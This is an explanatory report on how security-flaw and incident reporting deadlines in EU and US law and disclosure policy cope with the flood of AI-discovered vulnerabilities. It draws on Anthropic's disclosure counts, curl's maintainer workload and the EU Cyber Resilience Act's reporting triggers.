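# Reporting deadlines for security flaws and incidents when AI finds flaws faster than they can be fixed

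## What gets reported, to whom, and which clocks run

Security reporting deadlines limit how long an organization can take to report flaws or incidents in computer systems. A flaw, or vulnerability, is a weakness in software or hardware that an attacker could use, while an incident is an event that has actually harmed or compromised a system or its data. Governments set some of these deadlines by law, and companies and research groups adopt others as policy. Reports may go to a government agency, the people whose records were stolen, a company's shareholders or the public. California passed the first American law of this kind in 2002. One of the newest, the reporting duty in the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), has applied to manufacturers since 11 September 2026.

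Most of these limits date from a time when finding a serious flaw took a skilled person days or weeks. Silvanovich (2026) wrote in *Policy and Disclosure* that Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, now finds several a week in programs where it once found a few a year. Anthropic (2026), an AI company that runs its own search, had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects by 2 November and knew of fixes for 629, about one in eight, although some of the reports may have been very recent and a project can fix a flaw without telling the finder.

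Project Zero will cut the time it gives vendors to fix flaws from 90 days to 30 by January 2028. The European Commission, however, has proposed giving organisations that lose personal data 96 hours to tell the authorities, up from 72. These changes are less contradictory than they look because the first concerns flaws and the second concerns incidents. The difference is easiest to see by following a single flaw until it leads to a theft.

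### One flaw, from discovery to stolen records

Suppose a Dutch company sells a program that businesses use to exchange large files. A mistake in the program lets a request written in a particular way get past the password check. A security researcher runs an AI tool on the program and gets a long list of suspected flaws that includes this one.

Most of the work still lies ahead, because the suspected flaw has not been confirmed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) uses "candidates" for the crashes and hypotheses that the company's model produces before anyone has checked them, and the company notifies a project only after people have validated the finding. The researcher in the example also confirms that the trick works before writing privately to the Dutch company. The day of that message is Day 0.

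The disclosure deadline starts when a finder reports a flaw to the vendor, and it is the time the vendor has before the finder publishes the details. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* gives the usual deadline as 90 days. Until publication the report is under embargo, meaning that only the people preparing the fix know about it. This arrangement is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). A finder who gets no answer can turn to an intermediary such as CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Its staff check the report, decide whether to take the case, contact the vendor and set a publication date, typically 45 days after their first attempt at contact. They also warn other firms that build the same code into their own products. If the vendor never replies, they send a reminder and publish anyway.

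The Dutch company's engineers have to reproduce the fault, judge how serious it is, and find out which versions contain it and whether the faulty code is theirs or a supplier's. They finish this triage on Day 20. Writing a repair that does not break customers' systems takes until Day 50, when the company releases an update.

On Day 50, the company has removed the flaw from its own code, but the flaw is still open on every customer's server. The time between a fix's release and its installation, called the patch gap, has become more dangerous because an attacker can compare the old version with the new one and work out what changed. Silvanovich considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers now exploit a flaw the same day its patch is released. Some operators (the organisations that run the software) have a deadline for installing fixes. A 2021 directive from the US Cybersecurity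 and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave federal civilian agencies two weeks by default, counted from the day CISA lists a flaw as exploited, which may be well after the fix came out. Many private operators have only the deadlines in their contracts and internal schedules.

One such operator is a power supplier with customers in Germany and Ohio and shares listed in New York. It has tentatively scheduled the update for Day 60. On Day 53 an attacker gets in through the unpatched server, and on Day 54 the attacker copies the billing records. The flaw has now led to an incident, but nobody at the company has noticed.

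The Dutch manufacturer knows about the flaw for 55 days without owing any authority a report. Its own reporting duty begins on Day 55, when a different customer sends it logs showing that an intruder used the flaw. The logs are reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw, which makes it an actively exploited vulnerability. Under the CRA, the manufacturer then owes an early warning by Day 56 and a fuller notification by Day 58.

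On Day 70, staff at the power supplier find an account they do not recognise, which starts the deadlines for the supplier's reports to the authorities. EU law on essential services requires a first warning to the cybersecurity authorities by Day 71. Because German customers' data are involved, the supplier must also notify a data protection authority by Day 73.

Notices to victims and investors come last, and their deadlines start from different events. Ohio law gives a company 45 days from discovering a breach to tell affected residents, so the letters must go out by Day 115. The investor deadline starts only when management decides that the incident is material, meaning important enough to matter to people buying or selling the shares. If the board decides this on Day 80, the supplier must disclose the incident within four business days.

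By that time the researcher's 90 days have almost run out, and on Day 90 the technical details become public. Attackers who could not have worked out how to exploit the flaw themselves can then attack anyone who has not installed the update.

None of these clocks starts on Day 53, the day of the break-in. The finder's deadline runs from a report, and the federal installation deadline runs from an official listing. The rest depend on what an organisation has noticed or decided, so one that notices late or decides slowly can report late without breaking the rule. The drafters had little choice, since nobody can report an event they do not know about, but the reporting window is therefore only part of the delay victims face. In the example, the power supplier could meet every legal limit and its Ohio customers could still learn of the theft 61 days after it happened.

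### Why a rule for flaws misfires on incidents

A flaw is present in every copy of a product, and the only party that can remove it is usually the manufacturer or, in open-source software, the maintainer (the person or group responsible for the project, often unpaid). An incident happens to a particular organisation on a particular date, and the people who most need to hear about it are those it harmed and those the same attacker may target next.

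Secrecy can therefore protect customers while a flaw has no fix, but it can harm them after a theft. Each additional person who knows the details of an unfixed flaw might leak them, and publishing them helps attackers before customers can defend themselves. After a theft, the attacker already has the data. Keeping quiet then protects the organisation's reputation and perhaps a police investigation, while customers go on using passwords and account numbers that criminals hold.

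The number of incident reports depends on how active attackers are and how well organisations detect them, while the number of flaw reports depends largely on how much people search for flaws. Searching now takes much less effort.

If an incident rule had applied to flaws, requiring a warning within 24 hours and a notification within 72, the Dutch company would have had to write to an authority on Day 1 about a fault it had not yet reproduced. For the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported by early November, the same rule would generate more than 10,000 filings before anyone wrote a final report. The authority would also hold a catalogue of unrepaired weaknesses that a hostile intelligence service would want to steal.

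The reverse mistake would be to give the power supplier 90 days of confidentiality after it discovered the theft. Its customers would then learn only on Day 160 that criminals had held their bank details since Day 54.

An actively exploited vulnerability falls between the two. It is still a flaw, so publishing the details can help new attackers, but at least one attacker already has them, so secrecy protects users less. Project Zero shortens its 90-day deadline to seven days when it finds evidence of real attacks. The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes fast reports to national computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs), not to the public. The receiving CSIRT normally passes a report to its counterparts in other member states without delay, but may hold it back in exceptional circumstances. Under the CRA, the final report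 on a flaw is due 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available. The final report on a severe incident is due one month after the 72-hour notification, even if the organisation is still recovering.

Even a rule that covers only incidents can produce too many reports if it defines an incident loosely. When CISA proposed a reporting rule for American critical infrastructure, commenters objected that its definition would flood the agency with low-impact reports, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). The commenters were mostly companies that would have to file, and they had an interest in a narrow rule. But the objection does not depend on their motives, because an agency gets little warning if it receives more reports than its staff can read.

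### The main rules as they stood in November 2026

| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRA (EU, product makers) | Awareness of an actively exploited flaw or a severe incident | National CSIRT and ENISA | 24 hours, then 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix (flaw) or one month after the 72-hour notification (incident) |
| NIS2 (EU, essential and important services) | Awareness of a significant incident | National CSIRT or other authority | 24 hours, then 72 hours; final report one month after the notification |
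| GDPR (EU, personal data) | Awareness of a breach likely to put people at risk | Data protection authority; the people affected, if the risk is high | 72 hours; for individuals, "without undue delay" |
| CIRCIA (US, critical infrastructure), not yet in force | Reasonable belief that an incident occurred; payment of a ransom | CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment |
| SEC rule (US, listed companies) | Decision that an incident is material | Investors, by public filing | Four business days |
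| US state breach laws | Discovery of a breach of residents' data | Residents, often also the state attorney general | Commonly 30 to 60 days where the law fixes a number |
| CERT/CC policy | Initial report or first contact attempt | Public | 45 days |
| Industry norm | Report to the vendor | Public | 90 days |

Several of these deadlines may change. The CRA's are new and fixed, and the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page confirms them. The GDPR, the EU's general law on personal data, still sets a 72-hour deadline while the legislature considers the Commission's proposal to extend it to 96 hours. The proposal would also limit the reporting duty to higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on the wider package in October, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data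 rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reported that talks with the Parliament had not yet begun.

In the United States, the rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) had been waiting for White House approval since 1 October. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). In May 2025, a group of banking associations petitioned the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to drop its four-day rule, according to DLA Piper's *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules* (2025). No repeal appears to have followed.

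The 90-day norm is the least stable of these deadlines. Project Zero moves to 60 days on 2 February 2027, and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy keeps 90 days only for flaws the company reports before 1 January 2027.

The rows also overlap. The power supplier's break-in fell under four of them, and would fall under a fifth if CIRCIA were in force and covered the company. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), a consultancy's account of a panel convened by the US Government Accountability Office, describes the same overlap at American utilities, where one incident can require reports to several federal agencies that define it differently and start their deadlines at different moments.

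### What a deadline might do to the people under it

The effect of changing a deadline depends on how people respond to it. A deadline may push a vendor to fix a flaw sooner because publication is coming. Meeting it may instead take up hours needed for the repair. Or it may lead people to avoid learning about problems because of the consequences of knowing. If the first effect dominates, shorter deadlines are better. If the second does, shorter deadlines make matters worse, and legislators should cut or merge reports. If the third does, the length hardly matters, and the problem is what starts the clock and what happens after a report.

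Practitioners disagree about whether shorter disclosure deadlines help. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* defends publication on the ground that people who find flaws and see no responsible way to disclose them often feel obliged to go public to force the vendor to act. But it also calls 45 days "a pretty tough deadline for a large organization" and argues that a shorter one would not realistically help. Silvanovich thinks a shorter deadline will help if it is introduced in stages. The vendors Project Zero consulted worried that moving too fast might lead them to fix Project Zero's flaws ahead of more serious ones that others had reported, or to conclude that they could not meet the deadline and stop trying. These are all judgements by experienced people, not measurements.

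Researchers could use Project Zero's cut to a 60-day deadline in February 2027 to test whether a shorter deadline speeds up repairs. They could compare how long the same vendors take to fix flaws reported by Project Zero and by everyone else, before and after the change. For example, the typical repair might take 55 days for both groups beforehand. If Project Zero's flaws then take 40 days and the others still take 55, the deadline has sped up repairs. If Project Zero's flaws take 40 days but the others rise to 70, vendors have mostly moved the same engineers from other people's reports to Project Zero's. A growing share of Project Zero's flaws with no fix by the deadline would suggest that vendors had given up on meeting it. The comparison with other people's reports is essential because AI tools are also speeding up the writing of fixes, so repair times might fall even without a deadline.

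Time records would show how many staff hours reporting to authorities takes. If a power supplier's six security staff have 240 working hours between them in the first week after a break-in, four reports that each take 12 staff hours would use a fifth of that time. Whether this delays recovery depends on who does the writing. Lawyers can fill in a form while engineers shut out the intruder, but only the engineers can answer the questions on it. A convincing study would compare recovery times at similar organisations, some owing one report and others several. It would also check whether the authorities used the reports to warn anyone, since a report that prevents another break-in may be worth 12 hours of staff time.

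The preference for not knowing is the hardest of the three to detect because it leaves little evidence. Possible signs are that companies scan their own systems less often after a reporting law takes effect, close the programmes through which outsiders submit flaws, or learn of a growing share of their breaches from police, customers or the criminals themselves. A fall in reported incidents could result from either better security or less looking, so researchers need a count that does not depend on the organisation's own vigilance, such as the number of victims that extortion gangs name on their websites. If reports fell by a fifth while that number stayed the same, fewer attacks would be a poor explanation. Legislators can partly address the problem through constructive knowledge, a legal standard that treats a person as knowing what reasonable care would have revealed. This reduces the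 advantage of looking away but leads to disputes over how much looking was reasonable.

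## How many flaws arrive, and where the work piles up

A deadline works only if the people under it can keep up, so anyone revising one needs to know how many reports arrive, how many the recipients finish, and where the unfinished ones wait. A shorter deadline for vendors does nothing for a flaw that the finder has not yet checked and reported.

Anthropic publishes a count of flaws at each step from a model's first suspicion to a finished repair. It began searching in earnest with Project Glasswing, a programme launched on 7 April 2026. The programme gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had held back from general release because attackers could misuse it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), these partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software within a month. Anthropic itself scanned over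 1,000 open-source projects, and its disclosure dashboard covers only this open-source work. All software makers together therefore face more flaws than the dashboard's totals suggest.

### From suspicion to repair

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 of those, or 94.2%. Reviewers triage each finding and write the report that will go to the project.

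Anthropic counts a finding as confirmed if the fault is real, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it, for instance because the faulty code rarely runs. That percentage therefore measures how often the reported faults are real, but not how many deserve urgent attention. The firms had also looked at only one candidate in six. Since Anthropic gives priority to findings that look critical or serious, a smaller share of the rest may be real.

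Outside reviewers had checked 1,862 of the 5,087 reports that maintainers had received. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, and warns that these may include false positives. That left more than 4,000 confirmed findings that had not gone out as reviewed reports. Some were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic also acknowledges that it has many confirmed bugs it lacks the capacity to report.

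Unreviewed findings therefore pile up first with the finder, and the backlog is growing quickly. In early October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which about 6,000 had been reviewed, and described the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings. Within about a month, the list had grown by almost 9,000 candidates, while reviewers had got through roughly 400.

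Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports, meaning only that they had replied, and had released patches for 629. Because of the patch gap, even that number overstates how many flaws are no longer dangerous. The dashboard also lists 733 public identifiers, more than the number of patches, because a flaw can have two identifiers and can receive them before a fix exists.

### Why the queue grows under any deadline

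Anthropic first published these counts on 22 May, so we can calculate the rates of reporting and fixing over the next 164 days.

| Count | 22 May | 2 November | Added per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Of these, sent without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 | 13 |
| Reports with a known patch | 97 | 629 | 3 |
| Reports with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 | 18 |

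Each day, the backlog grows by the number of reports that arrive minus the number that leave. With 21 arriving and 3 leaving, it grows by 18 a day. If both rates held for another 164 days, the existing backlog would grow to about 7,400 reports.

If maintainers fix 3 reports for every 21 they receive, then in the long run no more than about 15% can have a fix when their deadline expires, whether the deadline is 30 days or 90. Either way, about 18 flaws a day would become public without a fix, and the shorter deadline would only make them public 60 days sooner. A deadline can shrink the backlog only if it leads maintainers to fix more or finders to send less. Otherwise, it affects only which flaws get fixed first.

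By the same numbers, a report filed on 2 November would wait nearly four years for its turn if all the reports were in one queue (4,458 reports at about 3.2 a day). This is not a forecast, because the reports were spread over 680 projects. A project with one report may fix it within a week, while another has dozens. A legislator would learn more from the waiting times of the slowest tenth of projects than from the average.

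The patch count makes progress look worse than it is, because patches lag behind reports and the count misses some unannounced fixes, which Anthropic has to find by scanning the projects' code. In May, the company gave both reasons for its low count and also cited the load its reports were adding to an "already-overloaded security ecosystem".

The lag explains less now than it did in May. All 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May had passed the 90-day mark by 20 August. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, which is very unlikely, only 39% would have had a known fix by November. If lag were the only cause, patches would also have sped up as the older reports matured. The dashboard showed 421 patches in late August, which means maintainers released about 3.4 a day until then and about 3.1 a day afterwards.

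Unannounced fixes could matter more, but they would have to be very common for repairs to keep up with incoming flaws. Even if Anthropic had missed one fix for every fix it found, maintainers would have been repairing fewer than seven flaws a day while 21 arrived.

The weakest part of the backlog calculation is that it still counts reports that maintainers closed after finding no real danger, because Anthropic doesn't publish how many reports were rejected. The true backlog is therefore smaller than 4,458. An authority that wants to know whether recipients are keeping up should ask how many reports they have closed for any reason and how old the open ones are.

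### Whether the counts can be trusted

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on flaws and their exploitation, has compared Anthropic's totals with its disclosure ledger. The ledger contains a digital fingerprint of each finding, which lets outsiders check that Anthropic has not altered the details it adds after the disclosure deadline. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, written in June, Garrity found ten flaws that Anthropic had not revealed even though the 90-day deadline had passed. He also calculated that, at the pace of the first 60 days, the company would need about 2.4 years to send maintainers everything on its list. The same calculation for November gives more than four years, although many candidates would be ruled out when checked.

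In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked the ledger again after its late-August update. The dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. It also marked 245 findings as withdrawn, which led him to doubt the high confirmation rate.

The gap between 421 and 202 may be partly due to timing, since Anthropic generally waited about 45 days after a patch before publishing details. The withdrawals are weaker evidence than they look, because Anthropic withdraws an entry when it retracts a finding, but also when the finding duplicates a known issue or when an edit to the details produces a new fingerprint and a new entry. Garrity's broader complaint about record-keeping has held up better. In the November update, Anthropic lowered its totals for reported and acknowledged flaws after finding that many reports duplicated others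 it had made. The lower totals understate how many reports maintainers received, because they exclude the duplicates.

His most useful finding is that Claude rated flaws as more severe than the maintainers did. Among flaws that both had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. The details of these flaws were already public, so they may not be typical. But in Anthropic's own check in May, reviewers also disagreed with many of the model's ratings. Of 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical, they agreed with the rating for 62.4%. The effect of a rule that sets a shorter deadline for serious flaws will therefore depend heavily on whose rating it uses.

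Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Other people evidently find some of the same flaws while a report waits to be sent.

### What a report costs the person who receives it

Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and works on it full-time, estimates that this tool and code library for transferring data has perhaps thirty billion installations. In May, he wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that the project was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In his newsletter *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026, he put the rate at about ten a day, at least for a weekend and the days after it.

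After triage confirms a flaw, someone still has to write a patch, trace when the mistake entered the code, draft a public advisory and correspond with the researcher. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, put the work at hours to days per report and added that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. If the average were only four hours, ten reports a day would occupy five people full-time.

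Stenberg also quoted an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them, at half an hour of an engineer's time each, cost $128,000 before any repairs.

More accurate reports have not reduced maintainers' work. Until early 2026, curl's problem was AI-generated reports of invented functions and crashes that never happened, and on 1 February the project stopped paying rewards for reports. The reports that followed were mostly accurate about the code, but they took longer to handle because a maintainer can dismiss an invented function in minutes and has to think about a real mistake. These reports are often wrong about whether the mistake matters for security.

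In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg went through all 45 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scanning service claimed to have found in a batch it sent in November. The curl team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. The other four were not bugs, and the change suggested for one of them would have created the flaw it warned about. The service therefore found a real fault in 41 of 45 cases (91%), which is close to the rate Anthropic reports for its reviewed findings, but only 11% of its claims were vulnerabilities.

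Other projects would probably accept a larger share of the reports, because few have been scrutinized as much as curl, and curl's team recently became stricter about what counts as a low-severity flaw. Still, Anthropic also found the high-severity flaw that curl fixed in October, the project's first since 2023, and the team moved its release up by a few weeks to get the fix out.

The curl team took all of July off from vulnerability reports, one of several ways it has tried to cope with the load. Curl is among the organisations allowed to assign identifiers to flaws, and a rule requires them to respond within 72 hours in some critical cases. Someone reminded the team of this before the break. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg recalled replying that the team could ignore such reports and that the body above it could step in if necessary. No such case arose. This is a small warning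 to drafters, because the 72-hour rule did not deter volunteers who were ready to stop answering.

Since 26 October, the curl team has asked researchers to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them, and has kept only the serious ones private. More than 90% of submissions over the last few years fell below high severity, so the change in effect ends the embargo for nearly all reports. Stenberg (2026) announced it in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* and called it a step in "a survival strategy".

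Other projects report similar strain. A Linux Foundation survey found that low-quality AI submissions hit large projects hardest and that their maintainers rank burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down because they need more time to design patches. Anthropic's disclosure policy now commits it to contact a project before sending a large batch of reports and to try to agree on a pace the maintainers can sustain.

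Pacing reports protects maintainers but does not shorten the queue. The unreported flaws stay on the finder's list, unknown to the people who could fix them.

If maintainers leave, reports are also resolved more slowly. In October a member of curl's security team stepped down, and the maintainers of Mbed TLS, a widely used encryption library, announced that they would stop in April 2027. Stenberg, who shared both pieces of news, did not blame the flood of reports for either. Still, a replacement team needs months to learn the code, and reports would keep arriving during that time.

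### The public catalogues

Most flaws that become public receive a shared reference number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) then adds information such as a severity score and the affected products. Operators' scanning tools use this information to rank which fixes to install first.

Submissions to the CVE list rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and the NVD can no longer keep up, so its staff now add details only for the highest-risk entries, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), an analysis of the patching shortfall by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Most of that growth came before models like Mythos Preview existed, so AI has added to an existing backlog. An operator whose tools rely on an official score may now wait indefinitely for one, even if someone is already exploiting the flaw. A law that tied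 its installation deadline to that score would have the same problem.

The CVE list is also a poor measure of how many flaws are being found. Epoch AI, a research group, counted entries from 21 large organisations, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux project, to leave out less reliable submissions. It found a jump in 2026 and thinks that easier discovery almost certainly explains part of it. But a flaw enters the count only when it becomes public, which can be months after someone finds it. Projects can also change what they count as a vulnerability. Curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, and it would have confirmed more if the team had not begun to class unlikely cases as ordinary bugs. When an overloaded project raises its threshold, its count falls and it looks safer than before.

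### What has added capacity so far

Companies that sell AI models have offered maintainers help, and the effect on the queue depends on who checks the findings. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which sent curl its 45 findings, is free and voluntary, and no person reviews its reports before they are sent. Maintainers hear about flaws sooner but must sort the reports themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the service as built for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Stenberg's team may leave the service if the findings stay as trivial as the first batch.

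OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a scheme, begun in June, in which engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits check the model's findings before they reach maintainers. The engineers reproduce each finding, remove duplicates, correct the severity, and write patches and tests in the form the project prefers. In the first round they worked on 19 projects, identified hundreds of security issues and merged dozens of patches. OpenAI says this manual step is needed because even its best models produce a "high volume of false positives."

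A pilot by GitHub and Microsoft filtered even more heavily, reducing thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects, or about 16 each (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

Both schemes discard bad reports early, so fewer join the queue, and Patch the Planet also supplies people who write fixes, so flaws leave the queue faster. Engineers' time limits both schemes. Trail of Bits committed its entire research organisation to reach 19 projects, while Anthropic alone had reported flaws to 680 projects.

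Machine-written patches might remove that limit, but the evidence from curl is mixed. Several of the 45 findings came with a proposed patch, and a few of those patches were almost exactly right. More often, a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the 41 genuine problems were still open when Stenberg wrote about them. A good patch also saves less time in a project where deciding whether a flaw matters takes longer than fixing it.

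Companies fix flaws in their own code much faster than open-source projects do. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning and patching tool for businesses, its customers used a publicly available model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, about 100 a day. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to businesses being able to change their own code at once, while an open-source fix usually has to go through volunteers and a private disclosure process. The flaws in company code and open-source code may also differ in how hard they are to fix. But the difference in speed suggests that a single deadline for all recipients would be too loose for software companies and impossible for volunteer projects to meet.

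Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in computing credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers, on top of $4 million in earlier donations. The credits pay for more scanning and draft patches, while donations can pay people to read the results.

In June, Garrity noted that the strain on disclosure matched the concerns behind a new US executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. An executive order directs federal agencies, not the volunteers who maintain software, so it can shorten the volunteers' queues only if the agencies check reports and write patches themselves, or pay someone else to.

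Stenberg asks the companies that build curl into their products to buy support contracts, so that the project can pay more developers. During the July break, paying customers kept their support while everyone else's vulnerability reports went unread. This gave companies a reason to buy contracts, but no new ones signed up.

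## Choosing the event that starts the reporting clock

If a law required manufacturers to report every flaw to an authority, government offices would face a backlog, as finders and maintainers do now. The size of the backlog would depend on which event triggers the duty to report. The law could require a report when someone finds a flaw, when triage confirms it, when it has gone unfixed for a set time, when an attacker exploits it, or when it has done harm. China requires a report once a manufacturer learns of a flaw, while the EU doesn't require one until there is evidence that a malicious actor has used it.

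### The same flaws under five triggers

Anthropic's counts of 2 November can show how many reports each trigger would produce from one set of flaws, but they do not cover exploitation, so that rate has to come from elsewhere. In 2025, VulnCheck found the first evidence of exploitation for 884 flaws across all software, and the CVE list gained about 48,000 entries. If the same proportion (1.8%) held for the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, attackers would use about 94 of them.

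| Event that triggers a report | Reports | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a flaw | 37,966 | Every candidate the models produced |
| Triage confirms it | 6,009 | Candidates that outside reviewers confirmed |
| It is still unfixed after 90 days | Roughly 1,000 to 2,500 | Reports older than 90 days, minus all 629 known patches |
| An attacker exploits it | About 94 | 1.8% of the 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers |
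| It causes harm | No fixed number | One report for each victim |

The third row is a range because Anthropic does not publish the age of its open reports. It had sent 1,596 reports by 22 May, and about 3,200 by early August if it reported at a steady pace. Maintainers rejected some of these, and others were duplicates. The estimate of 94 is also rough, since VulnCheck's total includes flaws published in earlier years. Even if the true number were ten times higher, exploitation would trigger only 940 reports, a fortieth of the number discovery would trigger.

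Anthropic's models alone added 91 candidate flaws a day between May and November, while attackers worldwide began exploiting about 2.4 flaws a day in 2025, by VulnCheck's count. CISA added only 245 flaws to its list of exploited flaws that year, partly because it lists a flaw only when operators have a clear remedy to apply.

A discovery trigger would also discourage companies from searching for flaws. The $315 scan that produced 3,560 findings in one business program would have required the program's owner to file 3,560 reports, all of which the owner could have avoided by not running the scan. Waiting for confirmation would remove the false alarms, but the number of reports would then depend on how many reviewers a company employs. If Anthropic's reviewers had checked the whole list and confirmed the same share of findings, the count would have risen from 6,009 to about 35,800.

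An authority could use reports of unfixed flaws to see which vendors are falling behind, but it could learn this from the number and age of each vendor's open reports, without holding any technical details.

A harm trigger leads to a report for each victim rather than each flaw. In 2023 a criminal group used one flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to steal data from more than 2,500 organisations, according to the security company Emsisoft. An exploitation trigger would have led to one report, from the manufacturer, soon after it learned of the attacks, whereas a harm trigger would have led to thousands, many of them months later, when victims had worked out what they had lost. People whose data was stolen still need those later notices, but an authority that wants to warn other MOVEit users needs the manufacturer's report.

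### The EU's duty, step by step

Articles 14 to 17 of the European Union's CRA require manufacturers to report exploited flaws and severe incidents. Under the preamble, flaws found through good-faith testing should fall outside this duty, so Anthropic's 5,087 reports do not by themselves require filings.

A severe incident is harder to define. The preamble describes an attack on the manufacturer's development or maintenance work, such as an intruder inserting malicious code into the channel that delivers security updates. Article 14 is broader, covering any incident that is "capable of negatively affecting" a product's ability to protect important data or functions. Many break-ins at a software company could meet that test before anyone knows whether the intruder touched the product, so cautious lawyers may report many incidents that turn out not to have affected it.

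The early warning, due from the Dutch file-transfer company on Day 56, can be very short. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, a law firm's account of the rules, says it need only indicate that a reportable event has occurred and list the member states where the product is available. By Day 58 the company must describe in general terms the flaw, the method of attack, and what it and its users can do about them.

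The final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. The Dutch company released its update on Day 50, before it knew of any attack, so it must file by Day 64. If the attack had come before the update, the 14 days would still have started with the update. *Get Ready*, by Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, points out that the reporting duty does not itself require a fix. A manufacturer that never offers a fix or workaround therefore never owes a final report, although the CSIRT can ask for an interim one. Separate duties to handle flaws during a product's support period begin in December 2027.

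The manufacturer files with the CSIRT of the country where it makes most of its cybersecurity decisions or, if that is unclear, where it employs the most people in the EU. For a firm with no EU establishment, the country depends on where its representative, importer, distributor or users are. Because many large software companies have their European headquarters in the same few countries, some CSIRTs will probably receive far more reports than others. The receiving CSIRT passes the report to its counterparts and tells market surveillance authorities, the regulators who can order a product off the market, what they need to know.

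Manufacturers must also tell users in a timely manner, but the Act sets no number of hours for doing so. If a manufacturer is slow, the CSIRT may tell users itself. The European Commission's March 2026 draft guidance allows manufacturers to give details only to affected customers where wider publication would help attackers. The strictest deadlines therefore apply to reports to authorities, who cannot patch the product, while users, who could switch it off, have no fixed deadline for being told.

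### What the platform can take in

All reports go through the Single Reporting Platform, which ENISA opened on 11 September. The platform has no connection to companies' own systems, so manufacturers have to enter each report by hand in a web form, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Members of the Commission's advisory group of experts raised this in June. ENISA answered that it could consider a connection for manufacturers once it could tell from usage whether one was worth building, according to the minutes in the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity* (2026). A manufacturer's representative can file 20 notifications before the national CSIRT has to confirm that they act for the company.

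Such limits suit the EU's trigger. If all 884 of VulnCheck's exploited flaws had been in products sold in the EU, and one manufacturer had filed three reports on each, the platform would have received 2,652 filings in a year, or about seven a day. If discovery had started the clock instead, Anthropic's search alone would have added 91 new flaws a day.

ENISA does not appear to have published how many reports manufacturers have filed since September. It must send a report on trends every two years to the Cooperation Group, where EU governments coordinate cybersecurity policy, and the first is due by September 2028. Until then, legislators who want to judge the trigger will have to ask ENISA or the national CSIRTs directly. The most useful figures would be the number of early warnings, the share that turned out not to be reportable, and how often the warnings led a CSIRT to alert operators.

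### When a manufacturer counts as aware

The Commission published its final guidance on 27 July 2026. It is not binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that regulators enforcing the Act are expected to use it to interpret the Act consistently. Under the guidance, a manufacturer becomes aware when an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty that someone is exploiting a flaw in its product, or that a severe incident has compromised the product's security. In its March draft, the Commission also said that a manufacturer should assess a suspicious event immediately, whether it noticed the event itself or heard of it from a customer or a journalist.

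The draft gives no maximum length for that assessment. If the Dutch company's staff had taken five days to read the customer's logs, they could have argued that the clock started on Day 60. This argument is easier to defend when a company receives many reports. A security team that receives ten a day may leave a customer's evidence of a real attack unread for weeks without intending to delay.

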